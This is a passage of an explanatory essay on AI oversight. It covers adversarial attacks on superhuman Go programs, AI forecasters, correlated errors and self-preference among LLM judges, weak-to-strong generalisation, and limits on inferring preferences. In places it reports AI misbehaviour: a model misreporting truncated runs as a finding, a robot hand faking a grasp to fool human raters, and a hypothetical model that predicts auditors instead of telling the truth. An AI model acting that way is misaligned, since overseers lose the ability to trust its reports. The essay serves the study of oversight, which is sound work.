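Another commenter on the article doubts that efficiency matters much for safety, because few arguments about superintelligence depend on it and the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system goes from being smarter than people in some ways to smarter in every way. Someone replies that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, but accepts that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. I think the commenter is right about danger, since a system far better than its overseers at deception, say, could be dangerous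 even if it were worse than them at something else. But full efficiency does matter for oversight, because a system that falls short of it makes some errors that people could predict.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to play against KataGo, and this opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was examining 4,096 positions before each move. The researchers estimate that this makes it much stronger than the best human players.

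The opponent is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges positions in which a large group of its own stones forms a ring, treating the ring as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. For most of a typical game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Anyone who knows about this flaw can therefore predict that the estimate is too high. So KataGo was neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to the people who knew, although it would beat all of them in an ordinary game.

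The opponent started with random weights and learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. When planning a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Examining that many positions takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

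People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before a program found it. Once people had seen the program's games, they could use the flaw themselves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied those games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

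### Attempts to fix the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, a version of KataGo won all 50 of its games against the original opponent while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, using about half as much computing as its original training had taken. It won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

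Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. The other was to change the architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a transformer to see whether a different inductive bias would remove the flaw.

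They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table shows how often these opponents won.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

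All four opponents in the table again exploited rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated flaw that let opponents induce it to give away two stones for no benefit. An opponent that exploited this flaw won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a fresh opponent trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against an opponent that has stopped learning also takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 18 times as much computing on the attacks as on the defences. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might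 eventually protect a Go program completely.

The transformer result is weaker evidence about superhuman systems than the other results, because that program was only about as strong as the best professionals. It won two of the three games against professionals described in *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. The Go expert who had beaten KataGo also beat this program with a ring.

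Since the flaw remained when the architecture changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. If neither side ever builds a large ring, the program never loses a game by misjudging one. This would be another case of a learner whose own choices keep it from seeing the evidence it needs, but the researchers haven't tested the explanation directly.

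Later experiments with other games had mixed results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit frozen versions of Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents gained about 1 unit per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones, so more self-play did make Solly harder to exploit. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which studied a card game, agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers trained only one such opponent for each agent. Results against ordinary opponents don't establish how exploitable a system is, so an overseer who wants to know will have to attack it.

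### What the attackers needed

The Go studies show that a system can be far stronger than people on average and still make errors that people can predict. They don't show that an overseer could find such errors in every system, because the attackers had several advantages.

They could run KataGo as often as they liked and use a lot of computing power. If an AI model cost a billion dollars to train, an attack using 14% as much computing would cost about $140 million. The company that built the model could afford this more easily than a regulator or customer, and it would certainly have the necessary access. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be able to develop an attack on a public system and use it on a private one, but this would work only if both systems share the flaw.

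The attackers also had an undisputed measure of success, since the rules of Go determine who won. To train an opponent that makes an AI system give bad medical advice, someone must be able to recognise the advice as bad. The same method should work well on code with reliable tests or mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but an overseer who can't judge the answers has no such signal for training the opponent.

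Finally, the opponent chose half the moves, so it could steer the game towards positions that almost never occur in normal play. This helps someone looking for errors, but it means we can infer almost nothing from the 97% win rate about how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games. How much an overseer should worry about such an error depends on whether anyone will try to cause it.

### Can people still outguess AI forecasters?

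Forecasting tournaments test whether people can do better than AI systems without attacking them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts.

The bots' score on each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table shows the average score for each round, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

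| Round | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The best individual professionals were still ahead of the best individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

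The bots can tie with the professionals without being efficient relative to them. Suppose two events both happen. The bots gave them probabilities of 80% and 60%, and the professionals gave them 60% and 80%. The teams tie, but someone who averaged their forecasts would have said 70% both times and scored about one point more per question than either team. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of two different forecasts always scores higher than the average of their scores.

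On the summer questions, averaging the teams' forecasts must therefore have beaten the bots alone by at least 0.13 points per question, half the professionals' lead. The actual gain depends on how much the teams disagreed. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports that in spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. So people could probably still have improved the bots' forecasts. If the bots become much more accurate than people, simple averaging will make the bots' forecasts worse, though giving people's forecasts a small weight may still help.

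Other comparisons suggest that people have lost most of their advantage. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reports that in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

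Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it acknowledges that its own comparisons with language models use a small sample. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, which had disappeared by the 2026 rounds. But it names a specific error to look for, arguing that an AI's forecasts will follow the market even when it overreacts to news, if the AI is anchored to market prices. If that is right, people could predict the direction of the AI's errors after dramatic headlines, and researchers could check this against past forecasts.

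Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but points out that we don't yet know how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional questions. One example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are harder to check because we will only see what happens after the election result that actually occurs. An overseer could therefore have years of evidence that a system predicts events well, but little evidence about whether it gives good advice on which events to bring about.

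## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

An overseer who can't judge a system's answers can ask a second AI system to check them. Developers already do this to grade test answers, filter training text and monitor models in use. But the second system also has an inductive bias, so it only helps where its errors differ from the first system's. When both accept the same false claim, the overseer gets no warning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement.

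### The rate of false agreement

Suppose one system accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims, and another accepts a fraction p₂. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first system accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average over all false claims is the rate of false agreement.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so false agreement equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Since E₁ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its variance is p₁ − p₁² = p₁(1 − p₁). This gives

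false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one system accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they wrongly agree on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.28, the average in one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, raises this to about 2.3% (0.005 + 0.28 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95)). The maximum is 5%, because the better system accepts only 5% of false claims.

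The better system accepts 50 out of 1,000 false claims. The other system would reject 45 of those 50 if the two systems' errors were independent, about 27 if the errors had a correlation of 0.28, and none if the correlation were as high as possible.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

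Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

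*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

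Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

Similarity also affected how models judged each other. Nine models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

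### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding AI judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same error patterns as the models but made their errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

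To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose. The panel also did worse than its best member on two other data sets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

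### Models that prefer their own work

Models often make mistakes, and a model that checks its own work is likely to miss the same ones twice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that such a judge would need to notice. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who asked GPT-6 Astra to grade that report would be relying on it to spot a flaw it had already missed.

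Models can also favour their own work over other models'. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers, and every model favoured its own, including the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel as a whole ranked last. Differences in answer quality did not explain the preference.

However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that several capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured other models' output over their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the apparent self-preference comes from judges that can't tell which answer is right. When the researchers used models of similar ability as a baseline, self-preference almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems but remained clear on general-knowledge questions.

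### Forecasts of the same events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

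This correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast each event by picking a random probability between 40% and 60%, and half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are far too low when the event happens and far too high when it doesn't.

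All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would leave an error of about 11 points.

An overseer could add people to the panel, provided that they don't simply copy the models. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but Spiro found no clear effect beyond the community's general movement towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out.

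### Different families and internal readings

Gorbett and colleagues directly measured false agreement in 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five data sets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews.

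The researchers measured each model's judgement in two ways. They recorded its output, the probability it gave to answering "yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also used labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. Two models can reach the same answer through different internal processes, so probes might have revealed differences that did not show in the outputs.

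The table splits the average rate of false agreement into the two parts of the formula. Because many models output "yes" too often, the researchers adjusted the outputs so that the share of claims accepted matched that of the probes.

| Reading | False agreement | Part expected from independent errors | Part due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

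Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. A second type of probe gave a similar result. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since only they were trained on labelled examples.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. The average correlation between probe errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

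These models judged fixed claims with a single "yes" or "no", without reasoning first. The study did not test models that reason at length, which might do better, or models that check another model's writing, which might share more of that model's errors.

### What contradictions reveal

To measure false agreement, an overseer needs to know which claims are false. Consistency checks can find errors without that knowledge, by looking for answers that can't all be right. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed them in 2024 for evaluating superhuman models. If a system gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, at least one of these forecasts must be wrong, whatever the event is.

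Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of systems. They gave both systems two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both systems accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The fraction of cases where this happens is therefore a lower bound on how often the systems agree on a false claim, and measuring it requires no labels.

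Suppose two systems judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The overseer can then be sure that false agreement is at least 6%, although it is really 10%.

The bound can miss errors when a system accepts the false claim in a pair and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The system's answers are still consistent, so if both systems flip the same pair, the overseer sees two systems that agree with each other and don't contradict themselves. Analyzing the answers alone can't expose the error, because both systems could have given the same answers if the other claim were true, and they would have been right.

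With the adjusted outputs, the lower bound captured 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the data set. With probes, it captured 5% to 39% on three of the four data sets that had suitable pairs. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. Training a system not to contradict itself could similarly reduce the lower bound towards zero even if many of the system's errors remained.

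Asking a question in two languages is another consistency check, and it also misses errors that appear in both answers. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), models gave the same answer in both languages 11,401 times. Only 225 of those answers, about 2%, were wrong, but comparing the answers couldn't reveal any of them.

A probe's confidence helps somewhat in finding errors that consistency checks miss. Gorbett and colleagues found that 10% of all jointly accepted claims were false, but the share rose to 23% among the tenth of those claims on which a probe was least certain.

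### Does a shared error mean a shared bias?

Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the others. The 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' study assumes that every wrong option is equally attractive. If two models err independently, but each picks one wrong option in 75% of its errors and the other two in 15% and 10%, they will give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same rate.

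Test results suggest that some wrong answers are more attractive to models than others. *ADAGE* (2026), a study of analogies in three languages, found that when models made an error, they tended to choose the same wrong option. On the Arabic questions, 34% of the errors were near-matches and 27% were the least related options. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, people had marked some wrong answers beforehand as partially valid. Models preferred these to the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

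Differences in question difficulty can also make independent errors look related. Suppose two models never miss the easy half of the questions, and each independently gets 40% of the other half wrong. Each model has an overall error rate of 20%, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 4% of questions. They are both wrong on 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

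*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined both leaderboards with a statistical model that includes each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On one leaderboard, some agreement remained and seemed to correlate with the models' developers and families.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample misses a question because of the same bias, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, but the correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the data alone can't determine how much of the agreement to attribute to difficulty.

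This helps explain why Kohli reached a different conclusion. Kohli measured a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7–14% of the main panel's shortfall. A question that people find easy but every model gets wrong counts as a shared error under Kohli's method, but as a hard question under Jo and colleagues' method.

For an overseer deciding how far to trust an agreement between two systems, it doesn't matter much why they make the same mistakes. If both wrongly accept a claim, their agreement won't reveal the error, whether they share a bias or the claim is simply hard. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing one of the models won't help with a question that every model gets wrong.

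The correlation between systems' errors may also matter less than their accuracy. If two systems each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both will accept the same false claim 8.5% of the time. Halving the correlation reduces this to 6.2%, while halving both error rates reduces it to 3.5%. This is roughly the situation in Gorbett and colleagues' study.

For very accurate systems, accuracy and the correlation between errors matter about equally. With error rates of 1% and the same correlation, false agreement is 0.29%, nearly 29 times the rate for independent errors. Halving the correlation or halving both error rates would cut it by about half. The finding that accuracy matters more may therefore not hold for the best current models on tasks where they rarely fail.

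### Why might models err alike?

Shared data is one likely cause. Spiro points out that the major models all learn from large parts of the public internet, and so from the same narratives and mistakes. Across five subject areas, the models' biases correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared, as we'd expect if the models had learned them from people. But five areas are too few to establish that they did.

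*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Removing items with suspected mistakes in the answer key changed the average error very little. Shared text and features of the questions themselves remained possible explanations.

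Companies also use similar training methods. Goel and colleagues found that the link between higher accuracy and more similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary tests suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

Similar training could give models the same misleading rules of thumb. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models predicted which reading questions would best separate strong students from weak ones. 19 models' predictions ran opposite to the results from real students. These models tended to favour harder questions and longer passages, although harder questions separated the students less well.

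A third possibility is that better models converge because they are all learning the structure of the same world. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work that found models' internal representations grew more alike as their abilities increased. This would explain why better models agree on right answers, but their remaining errors would match only if they also had similar gaps in their data and filled them in similar ways, perhaps because of a shared simplicity bias. Two networks trained only on images of cows on grass could both learn to identify cows by the grass, even if different companies built them.

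None of these studies separates the possible causes of shared mistakes. If the main cause is shared training text, a checker that learned from different sources could help. But if the available evidence would mislead any capable learner, the overseer needs new evidence, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

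## What happens when the overseer is the biased one?

An overseer can also get new evidence from people. AI developers pay people to label examples and compare answers, then train models on the results. People make mistakes too, but the damage depends more on the pattern of their mistakes than on how many they make.

### Same error rate, different lessons

Suppose somebody labels thousands of mushrooms as edible or poisonous and gets 10% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, each kind of mushroom gets about nine right labels for every wrong one. A learner that uses the most common label for each kind will get every kind right, so it will be more accurate than the person who taught it.

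Now suppose the person makes no random errors but always mistakes one poisonous kind, which makes up 10% of the mushrooms, for an edible one. The error rate is still 10%, but the learner will classify that kind as edible every time, and more labels from the same person will only increase its confidence.

Testing the learner against that person's labels would hide the problem. A learner that labeled everything correctly would agree with 90% of them, while one that had copied the mistake would agree with all of them. An overseer who chose the learner with the higher agreement would therefore pick the one whose mistake would poison people.

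### Weak teachers and strong students

Nobody can yet test directly how well people would supervise a system far more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model outperforms the small one.

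"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures success by the share of the gap the student recovers between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher, a small model, is right 60% of the time, and the student, a larger one, would reach 90% with correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that developers rely on when they train models on human feedback.

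The researchers got better results by training the student towards a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own answer (rounded to yes or no), with up to 75% of the weight on the student's answer. At the maximum weight, if the teacher's label is "no" but the student leans clearly towards "yes", the target becomes 75% "yes". For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method reinforces the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it helps only where those answers are better than the teacher's labels.

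In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained student models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. But it hardly improved on labels from a teacher that used only some of the student's own features, because it could copy that teacher's mistakes. When the researchers added random noise to such a teacher's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the noise, so it had apparently filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

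They also tried making imitation trivial by writing the teacher's label into each question. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the method that lets the student rely on its own answers.

Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, which is encouraging. However, GPT-4 was not trained to predict small models, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may therefore be much easier for future models to imitate, and that their own results may be too optimistic.

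### Which errors does the student inherit?

Later theory explains why a student can beat its teacher at all. In the simplest case, the student can represent the truth exactly, and training gives it whichever function in its range is closest to the teacher's labels. If that range is a flat space, as in linear regression, Pythagoras's theorem gives

teacher's squared error = student's squared error + squared distance between student and teacher.

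The student therefore improves on the teacher by exactly as much as it disagrees with the teacher. If the student can match every label, the distance between them is zero and it gains nothing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a looser version of this result, which it credits to Charikar and colleagues. The paper objects that such analyses often assume the student can represent the truth, without explaining why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher.

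*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including that training penalises the student for fitting the teacher's labels too closely, or stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. Both also work by keeping the student from copying those labels. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but they needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

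Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. In one example, the teacher's average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We can get these numbers by splitting the teacher's error into two independent parts of 4 and 1, and assuming the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student inherits only the part it can represent, so its error is 2 + 1 = 3 if that is the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its teacher's, if that is the larger part.

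They also prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot always reveal whether a student is better or worse than its teacher. They construct two worlds in which the teachers give exactly the same answers and training produces exactly the same students, but the first teacher's student is better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. The worlds differ only in which answers are correct, so an overseer needs some labels known to be correct to tell them apart. The number of labels needed can be modest, because it depends on how many ways of combining the teachers remain in dispute, not on how complex the student is.

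A mismatch between the teacher's examples and the student's can also keep the student from outperforming its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose a small share of the teacher's photographs show an animal in an unusual place. In their model, if the student's photographs contain the same share, the student always outperforms its teacher, given enough of the teacher's labels. If the shares differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels. In experiments with ten teacher–student pairs, they improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which didn't require anyone to mark the unusual photographs.

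*Trust Functions* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that students inherit systematic mistakes unless something in the data lets them correct those mistakes. It proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. To do that for human labels, a developer would need to know something about people's biases.

### Learning to predict the judge

Paul Christiano and co-authors described a more worrying version of this problem in a 2021 report on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. They feared that a system might learn to report what a human would conclude instead of what is true, and they called such a system a human simulator.

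Suppose a model learns from auditors' verdicts how to check company accounts, and one kind of forged invoice always fools the auditors. The model could learn either to report whether the accounts are honest or to predict what the auditors would conclude. The two rules give the same answer wherever the auditors are right. On the forged invoices they differ, and the training labels fit the rule that predicts the auditors' conclusion.

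Removing those invoices from the training data wouldn't solve the problem. Both rules would then fit the data perfectly, so the model's inductive bias would determine which one it learns. Predicting auditors might be harder than checking invoices, in which case a simplicity bias would favour honesty. But a model that has read millions of pages of human reasoning may already be good at predicting people.

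Something similar happened in a simple setting in 2017, when OpenAI researchers used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The mistake was easy to spot from another angle, but there may be no equally easy way to check a long scientific argument.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

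A developer might try to correct for people's biases by working out what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. We see only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

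Suppose Anna always orders cake and never salad. Perhaps she likes cake and picks what she likes best. But she could also hate cake and always pick what she likes least. To state this generally, let −p be the planner that does with any goals what p would do with the opposite goals, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A rational agent with goals R and an "anti-rational" agent with goals −R behave identically in every situation, so observation cannot distinguish them. Any goals are compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the goals completely.

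As with the fatal and safe doors, no policy for ordering for Anna can give her what she wants more than half the time under both explanations.

Giving simple hypotheses more weight, as Lattimore and Hutter did in reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, doesn't help here. Adding two minus signs turns the first explanation into the second, so their shortest descriptions have almost the same length in any sensible programming language.

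Simplicity may even favour absurd explanations. One is that Anna values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and this one needs little more. A realistic explanation must also specify her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is therefore longer than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it.

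### What has to be assumed

The same construction would apply to physics, where we could split what we observe into laws and starting conditions in many odd ways. A physicist who only wants predictions can use any split that predicts correctly. But someone who wants to help Anna has to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour and imply opposite actions, so the physics case doesn't show that the argument proves too much.

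Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, will be sufficient. A later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, adds that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to better predict what people will do.

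Looking inside the brain may not remove the need for assumptions. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we could also identify the beliefs, preferences and biases in it.

Another option is to build a list of known biases into the learner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that this would fail if the list missed an important one. The paper also discusses a more forgiving standard of rationality, which allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. That standard would rule out an anti-rational Anna, because her choices would get worse the longer she thought. It is still an assumption, but most people would accept it.

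Harder cases involve biases that look like preferences. Many people would choose £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. An assistant has to decide whether such a person is impatient or wants help resisting impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when agents' patience changes in this way, their behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

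Experiments can help once we have made some assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adapts reward-tampering techniques to diagnose a user's hidden bias. The method could distinguish between a few plausible biases, but not between Anna and her anti-rational double, because both would respond to every experiment in the same way.

### Debate

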